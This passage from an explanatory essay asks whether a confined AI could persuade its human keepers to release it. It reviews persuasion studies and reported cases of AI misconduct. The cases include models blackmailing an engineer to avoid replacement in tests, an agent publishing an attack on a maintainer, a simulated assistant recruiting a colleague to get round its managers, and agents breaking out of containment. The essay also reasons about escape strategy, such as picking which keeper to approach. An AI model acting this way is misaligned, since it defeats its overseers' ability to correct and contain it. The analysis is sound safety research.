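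A much larger trial put the AI behind human writers. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, had an AI look up about 7,700 people on the web and write emails to suit them. The recipients worked at a university, according to Phishing Tackle, a security company whose blog gives these click rates:

| Type of email | Click rate |
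|---|---|
| Generic, written by a human | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by an AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human, for 100 people | 24.2% |

In one trial, an AI that wrote the same email to everyone did no better than a human. Personal details made emails more effective, and the human writers used them better than the AI did, though they wrote for only 100 people. The AI's advantage was its price of about three US cents per email. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, argues that the trial probably understates what AI can do.

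The low cost of phishing emails matters much less to an AI with a few dozen keepers than to a criminal with a million addresses. Still, the AI wouldn't need many recipients. If each of 20 recipients independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one will click is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But a click usually isn't enough by itself to breach a company's security, and a well-confined AI couldn't send such emails.

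The third trial shows how much the recipients and circumstances can matter. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked at least once. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and got up to three within a few days, which may have put them on their guard. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI was better than a human fraudster.

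### What a keeper would have that these people didn't

Unlike the participants in these studies, a keeper has been told to refuse. Hackenburg's participants could change their opinion of a policy without breaking a promise or explaining themselves to anyone, and Gressel's had no reason to turn down a harmless app. A guard can agree with everything a prisoner says about his sentence and still keep the door locked. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that an AI's effect on people's attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on what they do. An AI that moved a keeper's opinion by 13 points might therefore be no closer to getting out.

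As with the AI-box game, a real keeper would also have more to lose. No one in the conversation experiments gave up more than a few dollars or pounds, and most participants had volunteered to talk or text for a study. They also had no one to consult during the chats, while a keeper could ask a colleague about an argument.

An AI may be more persuasive to people who already know it. Most of the experiments paired people with a stranger, whereas an employee might have had months of good advice from the system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI adviser with a record of right answers talked nearly all of a small group of students into wrong ones, even though they had instructions to think critically.

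A general instruction of that kind is much weaker than warning keepers that an AI will try to manipulate them and training them to refuse, which none of these experiments did. The closest test may be Czybik's trial, in which ordinary university staff were sent a deceptive email that an AI had personalised, and nine in ten didn't click on it. They had to recognise one false message among all their real ones. A keeper whose AI can write only in its own marked window has an easier task, at least until he starts relying on what it writes there.

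## Have AI systems swayed or pressured the people in charge of them?

The people in the persuasion experiments had no duty to refuse an AI anything. In a handful of other cases, some real and some simulated, an AI system won over, threatened or attacked somebody who had power over it or stood in its way. How far each case supports the prison comparison depends partly on whether the AI was pursuing a goal, whether its target was a keeper, and whether it had any success.

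| Case | Did the AI have a goal? | Was the target a keeper? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA and a Google engineer, 2022 | None shown | Yes | He took its side, but Google kept control |
| A chatbot and a LessWrong user, 2023 | None shown | No | The user fell in love, but had nothing to release |
| GPT-4o and its users, 2025–26 | None shown | No, but they put pressure on its developer | It stayed available for about six more months |
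| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Yes | Yes, but fictional | Nobody tested this |
| A coding agent and a volunteer, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| An office assistant and a colleague, 2026 | Yes | An employee, but simulated | Yes, in the simulation |

None of these cases combines a goal, a real keeper and a success.

### Sympathy without a plan

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, to test it for hate speech. His concern grew when it started producing text about its rights and personhood, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). In one transcript, its replies described a fear of being turned off.

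Lemoine transcribed nine conversations and submitted an argument that LaMDA was sentient. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he also spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee and hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist. Lemoine disputes that he hired the lawyer. He says LaMDA asked for an attorney and he only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 for leaking confidential information, among other things. Google said it had investigated his claims and found them baseless, and outside experts overwhelmingly agreed (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*).

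Nothing here suggests that LaMDA was trying to recruit him. A model trained on human writing can produce sentences about rights and fear, especially when asked about them, because people write such sentences. Persuasion in Akbulut's sense aims to change a person's mind, so LaMDA may not have persuaded Lemoine of anything. He still came to care about it, whether or not he had good reason to. His technical knowledge didn't prevent this, perhaps because he wasn't relying on it. Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022) reports that he had concluded LaMDA was a person "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist".

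But Lemoine took LaMDA's case to other people, who could ignore him, and nothing he did gave the system new access. A keeper who could have released it on their own would have been more dangerous. Lemoine's case is also famous because he went public. Colleagues who talked to LaMDA and were unmoved had nothing to report, much like prison officers who refuse a prisoner's request.

In *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, a LessWrong user describes a similar experience. The user had worked in AI research and development for several years, had studied AI safety, and believed that advanced AI was the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but went from sneering at chatbots to falling in love with a character played by one. The character started debates about the ethics of its own containment. The user wrote that they might have been "helpless to resist" letting it out if it had been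 a true artificial general intelligence. In the podcast episode *Mind Hacked by AI*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution remembers reading the post in January 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the chatbot must have been much weaker than today's.

The user had no power to release anything, so "might have" is a guess. Tarwedge and Datawitch misjudged themselves before their AI-box games, and this user could be making the opposite mistake by overestimating the chance of giving in. Someone who has spent years thinking about AI safety may also steer a chatbot towards the subject of containment without noticing.

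The post is more useful on how the attachment formed. It grew with the hours of chat, and the user partly blamed the chat window, which looked exactly like an online conversation with a person. A commenter with hundreds of hours of experience agreed that the format matters. Other interfaces let people edit the model's text or compare several continuations, which makes it harder to believe in a single character behind the words. The commenter thought people could still become enamoured using those interfaces, but less easily.

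### A campaign to keep a model running

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these responses were among ChatGPT's users.

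On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The same announcement said that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Some users started building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI still retired the model.

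The first protest therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months without winning over the staff. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote in November 2025 that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". A company can give in to its customers even if its engineers have no sympathy for the model, just as Whitemoor's managers approved concessions that individual officers might have opposed.

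Nobody has shown that GPT-4o set out to gain supporters. Developers train chatbots to give replies that people like, and users' attachment could be a side effect of that training. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that made it too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem. The warning applies mainly to AI systems with many users, because a confined AI that talks only to a few employees has no customers to campaign for it unless its developer also sells access to a version of it.

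### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested what AI systems would do when they were about to be replaced. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read internal emails. It learned from them that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its responses and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or trying blackmail. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

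Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most models caused a company executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived". It also acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while a real workplace would usually offer other options.

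*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, objects that such a test can show that a model is able to produce blackmail but is little help in predicting how often it would do so elsewhere. It compares the model to an actor, whose willingness to hurt people on stage doesn't predict how he behaves at home. It also argues that such tests seem alarming largely because of their cover stories. A model told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another was better might waver between the two, but nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

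Anthropic's later research partly supports them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI usually goes. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it had little guidance on how to behave when it could act on its own. The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

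Even if this explanation is right, a model with a working email account could still threaten a real person by acting out a story about blackmail.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that no real engineer had to decide whether to give in. In Akbulut's terms, the tests measured propensity, not efficacy. The models also started with a ready-made secret, whereas a prisoner running a set-up has to create one first. The threat might well fail. An officer who reports a blackmailing prisoner has to admit to breaking the prison's rules, but an engineer's affair is usually a private matter. If he reported the threat, his colleagues would have a new reason to shut the system down.

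Newer Claude models do much better on this test, and the Jerusalem Post reports that they stopped blackmailing altogether, beginning with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these results may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can correct the tested behavior without fixing the wider problem. In unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which had no such training.

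The other reason is that a model may recognise the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of knowing it was being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Opus 4's 96%, so most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement probably doesn't depend on recognising the test.

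Kutasov and colleagues got the best results by teaching the model reasons for behaving well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave reduced its average rate of misconduct across three such tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Because those conversations were so different from the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

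### An attack on a real volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting package for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the package, rejected it. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word post attacking him on its blog.

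The attack didn't get the code accepted. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making, whoever had written it. But about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to its blog and hadn't read his account. His count was informal and he was the agent's target, though he had little reason to exaggerate its support.

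Because the agent published its attack at once, it had little left to threaten Shambaugh with, and he could gain little by giving in. He was also an unusually difficult target. In a follow-up post to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he already understood how such agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers, and had time to write a reply the same day. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be as well prepared.

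Shambaugh controlled what went into matplotlib, but the agent's keeper was the anonymous person who had set it up and who came forward several days later. The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes this operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and had usually answered its questions about comments with instructions like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and left the agent running for six days afterwards.

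If that account is true, the agent didn't have to manipulate its keeper, because the keeper had mostly stopped paying attention. Sykes called this kind of neglect "default" in guards who let trusted prisoners do their work. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. One piece of evidence that the agent acted without direction is that it published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

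The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained the description "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down", but no instruction to be malicious. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of the lines itself. Either way, it seems to have acted out a role, much as the models in Anthropic's tests may have done, but its target was a real person.

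### Winning over a colleague

An AI that coerces its keeper makes an enemy of them. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation in which an AI instead befriended someone who could act on its behalf. They had Claude Opus 4.5 play Atlas, an office assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, and let it discover that the company was about to publish a misleading claim about the safety of a new model.

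Atlas raised the problem with colleagues and then with the company's leaders, who said they had seen the evidence and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted this at first. After the company released the model, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas tried to write to outside auditors, but the system blocked its email. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was worried but afraid of losing her job.

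Over several messages, Atlas gave Jenny the evidence, warned her that it might soon disappear, and thanked her for believing it. It told her that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career and that she "wouldn't be alone" if she acted. When outside researchers began asking about the result, Atlas pointed out that a question from her would "fit naturally" into their discussion. She asked for help making the question sound routine, Atlas drafted it, and she posted it.

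Several of Topham's tools appear in this case, including sympathy and a feeling of togetherness, and the final request was small. The case differs in that the evidence was genuine within the story, Jenny often approached Atlas first, and Atlas warned her of the risks. Lynch and colleagues thought its hidden reasoning showed moral conflict rather than calculated manipulation. They still objected to its actions because its managers had told it to drop the matter and it used a person to get round them.

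They couldn't measure how often models do this. Each message looked reasonable by itself, so they couldn't reliably score the pattern automatically. An AI developer who checks a system's messages one at a time might miss the pattern, as prison staff miss the early steps of a set-up.

The simulation can't show that a real Jenny would have agreed, because another AI played her. That AI had instructions never to suggest going outside the company, but unlike a real employee, it had no career to lose. Lynch and colleagues were searching for striking failures, and this is one of the clearest they found. Claude Opus 4.7 usually behaved better, and in the most similar case it openly refused to help Jenny in this way.

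In a better-known case involving a real person, researchers testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023 reported that it had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, and the researcher may have given it other hints. The worker was a stranger with no part in confining the model, so this was not a case of an AI swaying its keeper.

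Developers' own tests of manipulation have the same weakness as the Jenny simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful had scored in the range the company associates with a harmful level of manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for the model and the targets were simulated people.

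The AI systems known to have left their test environments in 2026 did so mainly through software rather than by persuading people. This was true of the incidents Anthropic investigated, in which Claude models took harmful actions on the real internet. An AI that can get out through a software flaw has less reason to persuade its keepers, so these incidents are poor evidence that keepers are hard to persuade.

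## Does more intelligence mean more power over a guard?

Prisoners of ordinary ability sometimes get staff to help them. To conclude from this that a far cleverer machine would do so more often, we must assume that the skill improves with intelligence and keeps improving well beyond the human range. Barrat, Tegmark and Hinton supported this assumption mostly by imagining a wide gap between two minds, but a critic used the same kind of image to argue the opposite.

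### Children, mice and a cat

In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk attacking Bostrom's book, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking could study the cat and think up ways to persuade it, but he could do nothing if it didn't want to go in. Cegłowski anticipated the objection that Hawking couldn't use his hands. He replied that a new AI would be in the same position, because it would sit on a server and have to talk people into doing things. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but that would be brute force, and the cat might resist it effectively. Cegłowski added that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, a machine may be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like a cat.

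The cat can resist Hawking partly because it doesn't understand language, so he can't promise it fish or lie about where the carrier is going. A guard understands promises and lies, and today's AI models have learned from a vast amount of human writing. People do get cats into carriers, often by putting food at the back, which works without changing the cat's mind about carriers.

Barrat imagines a human prisoner guarded by mice that understand speech. Real mice don't, so the prisoner's intelligence would help only as it does with cats, by suggesting what to use as bait.

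In Hinton's comparison, the adult can talk to the child, but he also has candy and knows the child wants it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison and attributes the adult's advantage to greater knowledge, better reasoning, stronger psychological skills and a willingness to ignore ethical limits. It omits the candy and the fact that adults are usually in charge. An adult locked in a cupboard by a child would have neither the candy nor the authority. Even adults with authority often fail to persuade a 3-year-old to go to bed.

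| Captive or persuader | Target | Do they share a language? | What does the persuader know about the target? | Can the target walk away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Child | Mostly | A lot, having been a child | Hardly |
| Human prisoner | Barrat's mice | Yes, because Barrat says so | What mice like and fear | Yes |
| Hawking | Cat | No | How cats behave | Yes |
| Confined AI | Developer's employee | Yes | A lot about people, perhaps little about this one | Yes |

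The images lead to different conclusions because they differ in much more than the size of the intelligence gap. An employee, like the child, understands what the captive tells him and, like the cat, is free to leave.

### The case for a ceiling

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well. They tend to reject messages that fail these checks, which is why most propaganda and political advertising changes few minds. A keeper who knows that an AI may want to get out has a good reason to distrust its arguments for release, however well it puts them. This vigilance helps less against a request that, like Neil Moore's bail email, seems to come from someone trustworthy.

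A keeper can also refuse to release the AI without finding a flaw in its argument. Cegłowski, who calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person", imagines visitors in funny robes who spend an hour making an ironclad case that a UFO is coming. A listener who can't answer them may still notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. If a keeper treats every argument for release this way, a better argument doesn't help the AI. But the gatekeepers in the AI-box game were free to do this, and some still gave in.

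Some people barely respond to persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for their opinion after each of its messages. They sorted 84 of them into two groups. One group of 44 moved about 4 points out of 100 on average. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back. The sorting method always produces as many groups as researchers ask for, so there may be no sharp line between resistant and persuadable people. But an average shift can hide many people who hardly moved. GPT-5 was also less persuasive when it relied more on authority, such as what a doctor had said. Mercier would expect this if people saw no reason to trust the source.

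The other argument for a ceiling comes from experiments with models of different sizes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. On average, models trained with ten times as much computing power moved people's opinions 1.59 percentage points further. At that rate, moving them another ten points would take about two million times as much computing power.

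The line keeps rising, so this is a pattern of diminishing returns. But the modest gain was clear only among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the gain was 0.32 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.18 to a gain of 1.85. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

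These results are dated, because the newest models in the experiment are from early 2025. Size is also a poor measure of intelligence, since companies have made models more capable in other ways. Still, the results count against the idea that a much bigger model must be a much better persuader.

### Newer models and persuasion training

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested successive models on the same two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In an earlier experiment, they and others had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and real campaign advertisements. By August 2025, four newer models together clearly beat the advertisements. On tuition, the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

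In November 2025 the researchers repeated the test with newer models from three of the four companies. These are the results for the minimum wage, as the increase in the percentage of people who took the AI's side:

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 16.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 14.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 13.6 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 14.5 (GPT-5) |
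| xAI | 12.7 (Grok 4) | 10.7 (Grok 4) |

The two tests differed, so their scores, which show little progress, may understate it. In August the AI always argued against raising the minimum wage, whatever the person thought, while in November it always argued against the person's own view. Grok 4 took part both times and did two points worse in November, so the second test may have been harder. The other three companies' models led Grok 4 by an average of 1.2 points in August and 4.2 in November. That suggests real improvement in three months, but each estimate has a standard error of more than a point, so the change could also be due to chance.

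Grok 4's results don't fit the expectation that more intelligent models are more persuasive. It scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Yet it ranked near the bottom for persuasiveness in August and last in November. Instructions also affected persuasiveness. GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people when the researchers simply told it to persuade, and 11.0% when they told it to rely on information. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are substantially increasing persuasiveness. Their comparison with the older Claude model supports this, but the ranking of the newer models doesn't.

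Developers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

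The researchers also trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no significant difference. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite with 835 Americans who read arguments instead of chatting with a model. Training a model to imitate persuasive writing increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, a fairly small gain, and further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. Their model was small, and they had first trained it on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing the task, so the results may not apply to a leading company's model.

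A weak model with the right training can match a much stronger one, so an AI's power over its keepers may depend partly on what its developers rewarded. Nobody has settled which kind of training works best.

### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a review from that year that found AI no more persuasive than humans on average, and an earlier debating system that couldn't match professional debaters. But by May 2026, AI had beaten every group of humans in that paper's experiments, including champion debaters. Altman's forecast about persuasion has come true for text conversations with strangers, as has Hinton's 2023 prediction that AI would become very good at convincing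 people.

The evidence so far gives less support to Hinton's later comparison of AI and humans to an adult and a 3-year-old. The AI beat the elite debaters by only a few points and failed to win over about half of the people who began as opponents.

Bengio and colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to go much further. They argue that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that an AI might discover very different methods that we aren't ready for. They compare this to Go, a board game in which AI systems found strategies that the best human players hadn't imagined. Their claim would be hard to disprove in advance, because it concerns methods that nobody can foresee.

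However, a Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who has won. An AI that wants to practise on guards needs either real guards, who may report it, or realistic imitations. Barrat's captive rehearses its escape hundreds of times using copies of itself, but experiments by Moore, Goodman and colleagues suggest that this might prepare it badly. In these experiments, language models played the person being persuaded, and another model rated how human each performance seemed. Real people scored 80 out of 100, while ordinary simulated people scored about 65 and were too easily moved by a naive persuader. A simulation that kept track of how one belief supports another scored 81. Better rehearsals may be possible, but a model's rating of humanness is weak evidence that a plan rehearsed this way would work on a particular guard.

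### Does persuasion require reading minds?

Hinton thought AI would persuade well because it had learned from every novel and from Machiavelli, which suggests it would understand people deeply. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 uses this ability when it persuades.

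Researchers devised a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts in all. The target knows only five of them and starts out preferring a different proposal from the persuader's. Two of the four missing facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal. The other two would lead it to choose the third proposal, so a persuader who reveals everything loses. To win reliably, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and values, then choose what to reveal.

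A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]. The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed part is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The probability of winning peaks at about 7.5%, when n = 6.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them, and in the third, people used their own values. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in some games but not in others.

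| Target | Hidden: o3 won | Hidden: humans won | Visible: o3 won | Visible: humans won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the bot's beliefs and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. With people it asked even fewer questions, 0.4 per game in the second experiment, but it won half the time. The same messages would have won over the bot in 2% of those games.

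People were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they volunteered what they wanted to know. They may also have gone along with the persuader when two options seemed equally good, whereas the bot always stuck with its first choice. In the second experiment, people almost never chose worse than the bot would have, so o3 wasn't winning by confusing them. In the third, o3 may have won partly by changing what people valued.

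The results with human targets are uncertain. The researchers excluded more than half of those games, mainly because the target's first choice didn't fit the values in the game. The 94% comes from 18 games. Against people whose views were hidden, the differences between o3 and the human persuaders could be due to chance. The contrast with the bot is much better supported, with about 200 games in each condition.

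If persuasion doesn't depend on deep insight, a machine could become dangerous to its keepers before it understands them well. But extra insight would also add less to its power than the argument from prisons assumes, at least over keepers who chat freely. Insight would matter more against a keeper who, like the bot, says nothing about himself and ignores everything except relevant facts. Moore and colleagues suspect that humans may still be better than o3 at persuading reflective people, but they haven't tested this.

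Newer models may be better at this kind of planning. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had six models create beliefs in simulated characters only by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model could make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room by letting him see her there, sending him out and then moving her. Harder tasks involved what one character believed about another's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

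GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Two older, smaller Claude models did worst, and Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in between. Both humans and models found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. Even GPT-5 was less consistent than humans when the same problem moved to a different setting, such as from a hotel to a military base. The characters in the tasks also went wherever they were told without questioning it, and a real guard would not do that for long.

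### Arguments, targets and plans

A cleverer captive might argue better, choose a better person and moment, or find a plan that needs little persuasion. Most of the research concerns arguments. It shows that AI arguments have improved since 2023, but not that reasoning ability was the main cause. Researchers also disagree about what makes an AI's case persuasive. The experiments with elite debaters suggested that the number of factual claims matters, but Chen and colleagues found almost no link between an AI's use of sources and numbers and how much people's views shifted. Views shifted more when the AI suggested something to do, such as calling a state representative, and less when it argued with people directly. These are correlations, and an AI may argue more with people who are already resisting.

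There is much less evidence about choosing targets. Studies of whether it helps to tailor an argument to the person have conflicting findings, according to Akbulut and colleagues. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than one point. But they and the other researchers who compared models assigned people to the AI at random, so their experiments don't measure the effect of choosing whom to persuade. A prisoner running a set-up can look for a lonely or indebted officer instead of having to win over an average one.

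Choosing whom to approach, and when, could matter more than arguing well. Suppose that one keeper in 50 would help a captive, and that each of the others has a 50% chance of reporting an approach, which ends the attempt. A captive that approaches keepers in random order has only about a 4% chance of reaching the right one before somebody reports it. A captive that could identify the right keeper would succeed with the same arguments. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a failed approach could expose the AI's plan, and suggest that the AI could build trust before asking for anything. Nobody seems to have tested whether more capable models are better at picking the person or the moment.

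Greater capability helps most clearly with planning, if the results from Slater and colleagues hold in real settings. A captive with a good enough plan might need only an ordinary favour from a keeper, such as moving a file, and wouldn't have to change the keeper's mind about anything important. It might not need a keeper at all, as when AI systems got out of their test environments in 2026 mainly through software. Intelligence would then make the captive better at escaping without giving it more power over the guard, and even a guard who could resist any argument would be no protection.

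## How does a machine's position differ from a prisoner's?

Even if a confined AI were as persuasive as Richard Matt, who got Joyce Mitchell to smuggle tools into Clinton Correctional Facility, its chances would differ from his. Unlike Matt, it could be in many places at once, but its keepers might be able to read its thoughts and wipe its memory. They might also lose money by keeping it confined, whereas the prison lost none by keeping Matt in his cell.

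| | Human prisoner | Confined AI | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | One at a time | One for each copy that the developer runs | AI |
| Stamina and nerves | Tires, and may look nervous | Neither shows in text | AI |
| Knowledge of people | A few officers, closely | People in general, from a vast amount of writing | AI, mostly |
| Value to the keepers | Helps keep the wing quiet | Does the work the developer built it for | AI |
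| Trace of an escape | An empty cell | Possibly none, if a copy stays behind | AI |
| Testing | Nobody can rerun him | Developers can copy, pause, reset and rerun it | Keepers |
| Thoughts | Private | Partly readable | Keepers |
| Memory | Months or years with the same officers | May start every conversation afresh | Keepers |
| Friends outside | Often family, a lawyer or a gang | None to begin with | Keepers |
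| Body | Can touch, threaten and climb | None | Keepers, mostly |
| Wish to leave | Almost always | Depends on its training and its task | Keepers, perhaps |

### What helps the machine

A developer can run many copies of one AI, each talking to a different person. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI systems were already talking to millions of people a day. A confined AI would talk to far fewer people, but they might still include every engineer in the company.

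The copies may also work together. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, built a message board during a test, passed more than 70,000 messages across it and then broke out onto the internet. One agent was to go ahead with a task only if it accepted what the agents called "permadeath". Prisoners collude too, but an accomplice usually wants to escape as well. If a copy will accept its own end to help the others, catching it may not deter the others.

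A prisoner who has spent months befriending an officer may get impatient, and his voice or hands may give him away when he asks for the key. Text hides these signs. But a chatbot that runs only when somebody sends it a message has no time between messages in which to be patient. Vinge's captive could think for years while its masters composed a reply. Agents that work through long tasks by themselves are closer to Vinge's captive, like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh eight hours into 59 hours of activity.

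The machine's knowledge of people is wide but impersonal. A prisoner who spends every day near an officer sees her tired, bored and angry, and learns things she would never type into a chat window.

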